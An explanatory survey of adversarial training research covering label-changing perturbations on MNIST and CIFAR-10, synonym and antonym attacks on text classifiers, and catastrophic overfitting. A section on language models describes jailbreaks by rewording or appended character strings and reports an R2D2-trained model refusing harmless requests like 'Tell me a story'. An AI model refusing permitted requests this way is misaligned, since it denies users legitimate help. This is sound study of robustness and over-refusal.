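A budget of 30 is ten times the usual ℓ2 budget of 3 for ImageNet. Even with the most effective network, attacks needed a budget of about 9 before people chose the target class noticeably more often. These results therefore don't show that labels often change at the usual budget, though they show that the choice of attacked model can matter more than the size of the change. The table compares the studies on a common scale.

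| Study | Attacked model | Change per value if spread evenly | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues | standard | up to 16/255 | no limit | few labelling errors |
| Elsayed and colleagues | standard | up to 32/255 | no limit | class generally unchanged |
| Gaziv and colleagues | standard | up to 20/255 | 200 ms | almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | robust | up to 20/255 | 200 ms | about 90% of answers changed |
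| Bartoldson and colleagues | robust | up to 8/255 | own pace | 7.3% of test images invalid |

A standard model reacts to patterns that look like noise to people, so an attack can change its prediction while leaving the visible object alone. Adversarial training makes a model ignore most such patterns. An attack on a robust model has to alter something that the model still relies on, and the resulting changes often look to people like parts of another class. (The reasons for this have to do with the gradients of robust models, which a later section covers.)

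Bartoldson and colleagues propose correcting a benchmark by removing the images that AutoAttack can make invalid, but they identified those images by attacking one very robust model. An attack on a standard model might leave the same images recognizable, and an attack on an even more robust model might make other images invalid. To find out how many of a model's errors are reasonable, people would have to label the images from attacks on that model.

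Perturbations can also make images ambiguous during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse after a ten-step PGD attack like the one they used for training. The perturbed image could pass for either a horse or a dog, but adversarial training would still use the label "horse". They describe this evidence as preliminary and don't estimate how many training images become ambiguous.

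## How training beyond the label-change distance makes models ignore real changes

On CIFAR-10, the usual budget seems to change the true label of only a few percent of images. The budgets for MNIST are about ten times larger, and adversarial training still works there. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose MNIST to study what a model learns when its budget is large enough to change an image's true class. It was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand such large perturbations, and many researchers considered it close to solved.

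### Making one digit look like another

Because human labelling is expensive, Tramèr and colleagues built one set of altered digits without using any classifier, had people label it, and then ran every model on the same images. For each test digit, their attack works like this:

1. Take the training images of other classes and make copies of them, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. A slightly tilted 3 is still a 3, so the copies should keep their labels.
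2. Find the copy that is closest to the test digit in the chosen norm.
3. Alter the test digit to look more like that copy, within the budget.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the third step moves each pixel value towards the copy by at most ε. The attack also uses target classes for which the altered images tend to convince people, so it always turns a 1 into a 7 or a 4.

The ℓ0 attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It finds the pixels that differ by more than half the range, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. In one example, changing a single cluster turns an 8 into a 3, so the other two clusters are unnecessary. The attack chooses among the combinations using a generative network that scores how much each candidate looks like the new class. This selection halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from the originals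 in about 26 of 784 pixels.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as a label change if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original. The raters were reliable on unaltered digits. All of them agreed on 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

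| Budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Each successful attack puts an upper bound on that digit's label-change distance, but a failed attack is very weak evidence that the distance exceeds the budget. The difference between 37% and 88% at a budget of 0.4 suggests that the automated attack misses most of the digits that a person could change. Even at 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used, at least a fifth of MNIST digits can probably be changed into another digit.

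The automated rates may be slightly too high. For the ℓ0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged labels and 18 images without agreement, a total of 107 when there were only 100 images. An earlier version of the study, by Jacobsen and colleagues, gives 48 changed labels in the text and 55 in the table. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, it gives 14 in the text and 21 in the table. With 48 changed labels, the ℓ0 total is 100. The higher figures may include every image whose most common answer was a new label, since both papers use that looser rule to select images for testing the models. If so, the rates under the 70% rule would be 48% and 14%.

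### How often models agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested the models only on the images whose label had changed. The table shows how often each model gave the new label. The undefended model is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the two adversarially trained models use Mądry and colleagues' method. ABS models what each digit class looks like and picks the class that best fits the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white. The ℓ0-sparse model filters its input with a Fourier transform. All six models classify 99% of clean digits correctly.

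| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ0-sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

(An asterisk marks alterations outside the budget that the model was designed for.)

The model trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 has a robust accuracy of 92% at that budget, but it didn't agree with people on any of the images whose label had changed. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4 and agreed with people on 8% of them. A model can have high robust accuracy and still miss these changes because robust accuracy counts the original label as correct.

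The percentages come from small samples. At a budget of 0.3 they fit a set of 21 images, which means the undefended model agreed with people on seven and the adversarially trained one on none. The undefended model was also wrong on two thirds of those images, so robust training can't be the only cause of excessive invariance. (Models did worse at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to change a model's answer, even when it is enough for people.)

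The result also depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. In the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended model agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly less often than ABS (58%) and the ℓ∞-trained model (56%). On the ℓ∞ images, every model scored zero except the ℓ2-trained one, which got one image right. So the 2019 ℓ∞ results showed that robust models ignore real changes, but not that they do so more than undefended models.

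In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, Tramèr and colleagues varied only the training budget, training copies of a single network with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits. The same trend appeared on the ℓ0 images when they trained with budgets in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

Even models trained with budgets below 0.1, which are far too small to allow many label changes, were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than the undefended model. Robustness in the usual sense doesn't carry over to larger budgets as this vulnerability does. A model trained at 0.2 classifies only 6% of images correctly under a PGD attack at 0.3, yet it is more likely than an undefended model to miss a real change of digit at that budget.

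If perturbations within a budget of 0.1 rarely change the true label, training at 0.1 rarely teaches the model a wrong answer. The extra invariance must then come from how the model generalizes, perhaps because training made it rely on different patterns in the image. Keeping the budget below the label-change distance removes the direct cause of the failure but doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to real changes.

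### A correct proof of the wrong property

Attacks can miss a model's weaknesses, so some researchers train models whose robustness they can certify, which means proving that no perturbation of a given image within the budget changes the prediction. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TRADES) published an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For at least 87% of test digits, the model provably gives the original label to every image within that budget.

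Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that hadn't changed people's labels. It gave 96% of them their original label. It agreed with the human raters on 63% according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to its introduction. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the raters on only 12%, about as often as random guessing among ten classes would.

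The proof still correctly shows that f(x′) = y for every x′ within 0.4 of x, where f is the model and y is the original label. But it doesn't cover how people would label x′, and they would no longer give most of the hand-altered digits the label y.

The scores follow almost directly from the human labels. People gave 88% of the hand-altered digits a new label, so a model that always kept the original label would score 12%. On the automated images, where 37% of the labels changed, it would score 63%. The budget of 0.4 causes the problem, and certifying more images at that budget would make it worse, because the model would have to keep the original label on more of them.

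### Overly robust features

These models classify clean digits almost perfectly, even though they ignore changes that alter a digit's class. Tramèr and colleagues give a two-part explanation.

The model can fit the training data while ignoring real changes because no two training images of different classes lie within ε of each other. If two did, no model could be robust around both. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an endless supply of digits prepared this way might never include the smudged, in-between ones that the attack creates.

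To also do well on new test images, the model needs patterns that predict the dataset's labels and survive perturbations large enough to change the digit. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this number should be a very weak clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one. A perturbation of 0.4 barely affects it, because most MNIST pixels are so close to 0 or 1 that the perturbation can't move them past 0.5.

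They also construct a simple two-class problem in which such a feature provably exists. Each input has d + 2 numbers, all generated from a hidden value z:

z = +1 or −1, with equal probability

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

x₃, …, x_(d+2): independent normal variables with mean z/√d and variance k

The true label is the sign of x₁, which is always +1/2 or −1/2, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1/2 can alter the label. The parameter k controls how informative the other features are. In the real world, k is large. When k = 100, for example, x₂ agrees with the true label only 50.5% of the time.

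Datasets contain fewer odd examples than the real world because the people who build them throw such examples out. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.01, x₂ agrees with the true label about 99.5% of the time. They also assume that a small fraction of the dataset's labels are wrong, so x₁ does not predict the labels perfectly.

Now suppose the budget is 0.99, and take an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. An attacker who lowers both by 0.99 gets x₁ = −0.49 and x₂ = 0.01. The true label has changed, but the sign of x₂ hasn't. Two simple classifiers, one for each feature, then compare as follows (leaving out the wrong labels in the dataset):

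| Classifier | Budget 0.4 | Budget 0.99, original label counts as correct | Budget 0.99, true label counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign of x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| sign of x₂ | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

Adversarial training optimizes the middle measure, so at a budget of 0.99 it favours x₂ and encourages the model to drop x₁, the only feature that defines the class. At a budget of 0.4, a model can use x₁ and still be robust.

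Ordinary training on the same problem has a different weakness. The most accurate classifier on the dataset also gives a little weight to each of the many features from x₃ onwards. An attacker can shift each of these features by a small amount, proportional to 1/√d, and reverse the prediction without changing the true label. Models trained on this dataset can therefore be too sensitive after ordinary training and too invariant after adversarial training with a large budget.

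The construction proves that overly robust features can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't identify the features that real MNIST models use. The evidence for those features is indirect. The models generalize well to test digits but ignore changes that people see.

### A partial remedy

If x₂ and the later features don't matter to the task, someone who knows this can randomize them during training. Those features then no longer predict the label, so the model has to use x₁. This is data augmentation, the common practice of altering training images in ways that shouldn't affect their class.

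When training on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues drew ten small random rotations and shifts of each digit, ran a 40-step PGD attack on each version, and kept the most damaging result. Their invariance attack also starts from rotated and shifted digits, so they expected this training to make large budgets harder to satisfy.

Robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew, and training with budgets of 0.25 or more worked only when the budget started at 0.2 and increased gradually. On the altered digits, the augmented models agreed with people more often than models trained without augmentation, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended model. Augmentation can only remove misleading patterns that someone has thought to randomize, and training still gives every perturbed image within the budget its original label.

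This failure requires little learning. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a model that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the digit, which makes it robust to most ℓ∞ changes of less than 0.5. A picture of a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4 can become identical after rounding, so no classifier applied afterwards can tell them apart.

### What the MNIST results leave open

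MNIST is unusual in two ways that affect these results. Its pixels are nearly black or white, which is why a model can tolerate changes of 0.3 or 0.4, and a few strokes can change a digit's class. The automated attack works only on images that can be meaningfully compared pixel by pixel. None of the experiments measured how often models trained at the usual CIFAR-10 or ImageNet budgets miss real changes of class.

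Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same conflict exists for natural images but is hard to see, because no one can yet train models that withstand large perturbations there. They suspect that a few CIFAR-10 defences already go too far. Two of these aim for robustness at 32/255, a budget large enough to turn pictures of one class gradually into another. They also cite Sharif and colleagues' finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people. (Training becomes difficult well before that, at around 16/255, as the next section explains.)

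These examples make the failure plausible for large budgets on natural images. At 8/255, few labels seem to change, so any direct harm from enforcing wrong labels should be much smaller than on MNIST. The indirect harm seen at small MNIST budgets could still occur.

### Synonyms that change the meaning

Researchers who attack text classifiers usually replace words with supposed synonyms. Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel norm, so the list of permitted replacements serves as the budget. Software builds this list, typically from a thesaurus or from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for related words. The software keeps only replacements that meet a similarity threshold.

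The thresholds are often too loose. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an attack on a film review changed a "riveting" and "romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike". The attack counted as a success because the classifier's verdict changed from positive to negative, but a reader's verdict might well change too.

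Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether such changes preserved the meaning. Changes from two leading attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below 4 (agree). When Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity thresholds of the higher-scoring attack, TextFooler, and added a grammar checker, its ratings rose to about 4. Its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews and by more than 70 percentage points on each of the other four datasets.

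Other checks also found that these attacks often replace words with ones that mean something else. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters looked at 100 word replacements from each of several attacks, with and without the surrounding text, and tended to disagree that the meaning stayed the same. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined an attack that takes its replacements from the WordNet thesaurus. About 20% of the replacements were real synonyms, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the original word, like "competition" for "race" in "the human race".

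Changing a text's meaning doesn't always change its label, since a negative film review can lose its sense and remain negative. But the assumption that these attacks preserve the label is clearly less secure than the same assumption about CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Training on such replacements with the original labels risks teaching the model to ignore words that matter.

### Text models that miss antonyms

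*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested whether training against synonym attacks makes models miss real changes of meaning. It used the language models BERT and RoBERTa on tasks that take a pair of sentences as input. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, and in QQP, whether two Quora questions are duplicates.

The synonym attack could replace any number of words, while the antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. In one example, two questions were about the difference between analog and digital systems. After the attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them, a BERT model still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

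Chen and colleagues compared ordinary training with SAFER, A2T and their own method, BAT. SAFER randomly replaces words with listed synonyms during training and can certify the resulting model's robustness to these replacements. A2T is standard adversarial training, with replacements chosen to fool the model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT, so lower is better.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
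|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| BAT (triplet version) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made the models worse at detecting antonyms. RoBERTa showed a larger effect on MNLI, where antonym attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time after SAFER and 55.9% after ordinary training. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects.

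The evidence against A2T is much weaker. Chen and colleagues describe both methods as more vulnerable to antonyms, but in their results A2T raised the antonym success rate by only one or two points for RoBERTa and lowered it for BERT. When the attack added or removed a "not", SAFER made the models worse on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI. So the trade-off between the two kinds of robustness appears with SAFER's broad random replacements, and only for some changes of meaning.

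The ordinary models already missed more than half of the antonyms on MNLI, far more than the six to eleven points that SAFER added. Some of these misses may not be errors, because no one checked whether each altered sentence needed a new label. Chen and colleagues chose tasks where an antonym usually changes the label, but they acknowledge that changing "great weather" to "bad weather" can often leave the answer the same.

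Their results also don't show why SAFER has this effect. Its synonym lists may include words that change the label, so that training directly teaches the model wrong answers, as with MNIST at 0.4. Or the lists may be mostly correct, and the model may have generalized from ignoring synonyms to ignoring other word changes, which would be more like MNIST at 0.1.

BAT trains on both kinds of change. It alters each sentence once with synonyms and once with antonyms, and adds a term to the loss:

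λ · max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs, x_syn and x_ant are the versions altered with synonyms and antonyms, m is a margin and λ sets the weight of the term. The loss falls when the synonym version moves closer to the original and the antonym version moves away. On MNLI, this cut BERT's antonym failures from 57.5% to 34.3% without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. However, it protected against synonyms less well than SAFER, with synonym attacks succeeding 25.7% of the time instead of 10.6%. The method also needs label-changing examples that can be produced quickly and with little human work. A list of antonyms is enough for text, but the MNIST attack took minutes per image and people still had to check the results.

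### Refusals in language models

A chatbot that normally refuses harmful requests may comply when an attacker rewords the request or adds a string of odd characters. Adversarial training is meant to make it refuse anyway, but if training goes too far, the model may also refuse harmless requests. This looks like the MNIST failure, since the model gives its trained answer to an input that calls for a different one.

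*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses a budget much like the one for images. A language model turns each word or word fragment of a request into an embedding. The method shifts these embeddings within an ℓ2 budget to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to reply "Sorry, I can't do that" instead. The budget is 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. The models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

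Xhonneux and colleagues also varied the budget between 0.00125 and 0.3 on one model, Google's Gemma, along with a second setting of the training loss. Larger budgets made the model more robust to attacks but lowered its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The lower scores are a real drawback of larger budgets, but they don't measure refusals. As Xhonneux and colleagues point out, the standard MMLU test leaves out the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. A model can therefore score well on MMLU and still refuse most requests in an actual chat.

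A separate test for refusals used 40 harmless requests, phrased like the harmful ones in the training data. The model trained with R2D2, an earlier method that adds attack strings to the text and has no embedding budget, did worst. It refused "Tell me a story" as well as a request for bomb-making instructions that began with "Tell me". When the wording changed to "Could you please", it answered both. Models trained with the embedding method refused far fewer of the harmless requests.

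The dependence on phrasing suggests a cause other than an oversized budget. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands, so the model could learn to refuse blunt commands rather than harmful requests. Like x₂ in the two-class problem above, the phrasing predicts the right answer in the dataset but doesn't define the class. It also survives the attack, because a string added at the end leaves "Tell me" in place. The model could have learned this from the data alone, without any perturbation that turned a harmful request into a harmless one.

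It is also unclear what a label change would mean for shifted embeddings. A shifted embedding usually corresponds to no actual word, so people can't read the altered request and say whether it is still harmful. The labelling oracle would probably assign most of these inputs to "no class". A large enough shift could turn one word into another, but the 40-request test doesn't show whether that happens within the training budgets.

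Over-refusal has persisted in newer methods. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) let the model respond to an attacked request and, wherever the response is harmful, train it towards what a frozen copy of itself would write after seeing the original request, rather than towards a fixed refusal. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to what it was before. They report fewer successful attacks than with a leading earlier method and little loss in multiple-choice accuracy, but some increase in over-refusal.

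Akhondzadeh and colleagues define an attack as a change to the prompt that leaves its harmful intent intact. Image researchers make the same kind of assumption about labels, and it could fail in the same way here if an attack garbled a request until it was no longer harmful. To show that such label changes cause over-refusal, researchers would need to have people judge whether the altered requests are still harmful, then test whether refusals of harmless requests rise once the permitted changes start to remove the harm. Neither the MMLU results nor the results on the 40 harmless requests test this.

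## Why large budgets break training, and methods that adapt the budget or the label

On CIFAR-10, doubling the training budget from the usual 8/255 to 16/255 makes models much less accurate on clean images, and some also become less robust. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained a ResNet-18 with four methods at both budgets. They tested the models with AutoAttack, GAMA-PGD (a strong 100-step gradient attack) and Square Attack alone (one of AutoAttack's four parts).

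| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
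| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% | 24.16% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% | 29.47% |

(AWP is TRADES with an extra step that shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update. FAT stops its attacks early, as explained below.)

With PGD training, the larger budget lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and raises accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 by 11 points. With TRADES, it lowers clean accuracy and also lowers accuracy at 16/255, from 19.27% to 10.10%, even though the model was trained at that budget.

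### The frog that looks like a deer

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to conflicting labels. In their example, a picture of a frog looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. Adversarial training still labels it "frog", but the model also learns from clean pictures of deer in the same dataset to answer "deer" when it detects similar shapes. To fit both labels, the model has to rely less on those shapes, which makes real deer harder to recognize.

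The frog example shows that the conflict can happen, but nobody counted how many training images it affects. Addepalli and colleagues assume that labels don't change at 8/255. They report that many perturbations clearly change the class by 32/255, so they see no practical value in robustness at that budget. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the assumption about 8/255 isn't quite true.

Label conflict doesn't explain the TRADES results. A model that learned to classify deer-like frogs as "frog" should do worse on clean images but better at 16/255, where "frog" still counts as correct. PGD training fits this pattern, unlike TRADES. TRADES also got worse under Square Attack, which Addepalli and colleagues expect to preserve labels because it doesn't follow the model's gradients.

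They give no reason for the drop. A weak training attack may have contributed. TRADES searches for perturbations that make the model's output on the perturbed input differ from its output on the original, and they note elsewhere that this kind of attack is weaker than one that maximizes the ordinary loss.

### Training that gets stuck

Some failures at large budgets occur because training does not find good weights. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that on MNIST, training at budgets above about 0.35 did not reduce the loss enough, even on the attacked training images. They saw a similar problem on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate or the attack settings made little difference.

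What did help was to start from a model that was already robust at a smaller budget and train it for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at the larger one. Starting from an ordinarily trained model didn't work. Shaeiri and colleagues tested the results with a 200-step PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 only | 98% | 15% at 0.4 |
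| MNIST, 0.3 then 0.4 | 98% | 90% at 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 only | 87% | 18% at 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 16/255 | 75% | 32% at 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 32/255 | 33% | 16% at 32/255 |

To see why the starting point matters, they measured the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. At small budgets the curve was bowl-shaped, so gradient descent could follow it down. At large budgets the curve roughly kept that shape when training started from a robust model, but not when it started from random weights. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one line through a space with millions of dimensions.

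Addepalli and colleagues later tried the two-stage recipe with AWP at 16/255. Compared with AWP training from scratch, it raised clean accuracy from 71.63% to 75.28% and accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 from 15.92% to 22.61%. The final budget and the labelling rule were the same, so wrong labels can't be the whole reason AWP did badly from scratch. With PGD training, the recipe raised clean accuracy from 64.93% to 72.04% but lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 26.73% to 23.01%. Five epochs at the larger budget may be too few to change the model as much as training from scratch does.

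Better optimization can make the label problem worse. The two-stage MNIST model still predicts the original label for 90% of digits attacked with a budget of 0.4, even though Tramèr and colleagues could turn most digits into other digits by hand within that budget.

Shaeiri and colleagues also trained an MNIST model at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier should do much better than chance. The model was 80% accurate against the attack used in training. An attack with 1,000 smaller steps lowered its accuracy to 30%, and one that followed the gradient itself rather than its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The model had overfitted to the weak training attack. None of these stronger attacks changed the accuracy of the model trained at 0.4 by much.

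### Catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step attacks are slow, so some methods compute each training perturbation with a single gradient step. These methods are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that this happens because the training attack always moves by the same amount. The network can then reduce its loss just at the points where the attack lands, without becoming robust in between. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 and tested it with smaller steps. It classified 91% of images correctly when every pixel value moved by 5/255, but only 38% when every value moved by 3/255. PGD, which can stop anywhere within the budget, cut the network's accuracy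 to 0.2% at 3/255.

Larger budgets make the collapse more likely. Teymourian and colleagues trained models with four single-step methods at a range of budgets. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, apparently at the training budget.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
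| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

ATAS takes smaller steps for images with large gradients. MultiGrad computes gradients at several random starting points and changes only the pixels where those gradients agree. N-FGSM adds extra random noise before its step.

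At 16/255, MultiGrad has no robustness left, yet its clean accuracy is slightly higher than at 12/255. Someone comparing only clean accuracy would prefer it to N-FGSM, which is still robust. N-FGSM and SORA avoid catastrophic overfitting but lose 18 and 12 points of clean accuracy, respectively, between 8/255 and 16/255, so avoiding it doesn't stop a large budget from reducing clean accuracy.

SORA adjusts the size of the attack step according to how quickly the gradient changes. It calculates a maximum step α* from the gradient g before the step, its signs p, and the gradient g′ after the step:

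r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

α* = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − r))

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the gradient doesn't change, r is 1 and the maximum step, α*, equals its upper limit, α_max. As the gradient turns, r falls and α* shrinks. With SORA's usual settings for a budget of 8/255, α_max is 16/255 and α₀ is 0.02, so α* is about 10/255 when r is 0.5 and 5/255 when r is 0. SORA averages r over recent batches, then picks a random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

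On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue, it kept adjusting the step and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM.

In SORA and N-FGSM, the perturbations used in training can exceed the stated budget. SORA starts with random noise of up to ε and adds a step of up to 2ε without clipping the total, so at a stated budget of 8/255 a pixel value can move by up to 24/255. N-FGSM has the same maximum. Anyone checking for label changes would therefore need to look at the images these methods train on.

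### Telling the causes apart

The ideal test would compare a trained model with the best possible robust classifier at the same budget. Shaeiri and colleagues prove that finding this classifier is NP-hard in general, even with full knowledge of the distribution of images and labels. In practice, a few tests that need less computation can distinguish between the causes.

| Test | Stuck optimization | Catastrophic overfitting | Label conflict |
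|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked training images | stays high | low for the training attack, high for PGD | can fall while clean accuracy suffers |
| Start from a model robust at a smaller budget | training improves | single-step training can still collapse | wrong labels remain |
| Train with a stronger attack | may not help | prevents or delays the collapse | wrong labels remain |
| Ask people to label the attacked images | mostly the original class | mostly the original class | often another class |

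More than one of these problems can occur in the same training run. Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of catastrophic overfitting. It stayed high in the CIFAR-10 example above, but Teymourian and colleagues report clean accuracy of only 36.5% on PathMNIST for a model that was trained with the fast gradient sign method and had lost nearly all its robustness.

PertAlign, a proposed early warning, is the cosine similarity between the input gradients before and after the attack step. It adds almost no computation because training already computes nearly everything required. In one run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under single-step and PGD attacks visibly separated.

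A sudden drop in the similarity between successive gradients is a better warning of collapse than a low value. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Early in a PGD attack, the average similarity was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. Yet under attacks with a budget of 0.2, the second network had 68.2% accuracy and the first had 8.4%. The experiment covered only one small architecture and one dataset, but it shows that low similarity doesn't always mean a model has collapsed.

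To test label conflict directly, researchers could have people label the attacked training images, then train one copy of the model with the original labels and another without the images whose label had changed. If the second copy did better on clean images, and removing the same number of other attacked images didn't help, wrong labels would probably explain the difference. None of these studies ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

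### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) to use a large budget without insisting on the original label for every altered image. It builds on AWP. With a maximum budget of 16/255 and 110 epochs, it works as follows:

1. Set the current budget to 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raise it steadily to 16/255.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, about three quarters of the way through, use ordinary adversarial training. Attack each image to maximize the classification loss, then pull the output for the attacked image towards the output for the clean one.
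3. Above 12/255, alternate between two kinds of training step. On even steps, attack the image at a reference budget of at least 16/255 and clip the perturbation to the current budget. Pull the output for the clipped version towards a mixture of the outputs for the clean image and the unclipped attack.
4. On odd steps, use an attack that also tries to keep the image looking the same, and pull its output towards the output for the clean image.
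5. In every case, add the usual loss on the clean image with its dataset label, then update the weights.

The target on even steps is:

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean image and δ̂ is the unclipped perturbation. According to the supplement, α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the budget rises from 12/255 to 16/255. (The main text says that α increases.)

Suppose the model gives the clean frog image a 95% probability for frog and 3% for deer, and gives the attacked version 35% and 60%. With α = 0.8, the target is 83% frog and 14.4% deer, whereas the target in ordinary training would have been 95% frog.

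This softens the label but rarely replaces it. At α = 0.8, the original class still has the highest probability in the target whenever the model gives it more than 62.5% on the clean image. If the attack really has turned the frog into a deer, OA-AT usually still trains the model to answer "frog", only with less confidence, although Addepalli and colleagues say that a model should ideally follow the human label when it changes.

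#### Attacks that should keep the label

The attack on odd steps relies on LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures how much two images differ in a neural network's internal layers. Earlier work with human raters found that it matches perceived similarity well. The attack maximizes:

classification loss − λ · LPIPS(x, x′)

A larger λ keeps the altered image x′ closer to the original x, but if λ is too large, the attack is too weak to be useful. OA-AT raises λ from 0 to 1 over the last quarter of training. It computes LPIPS with a running average of the model it is training, because AlexNet, which earlier work had used, couldn't separate label-changing attacks from label-preserving ones.

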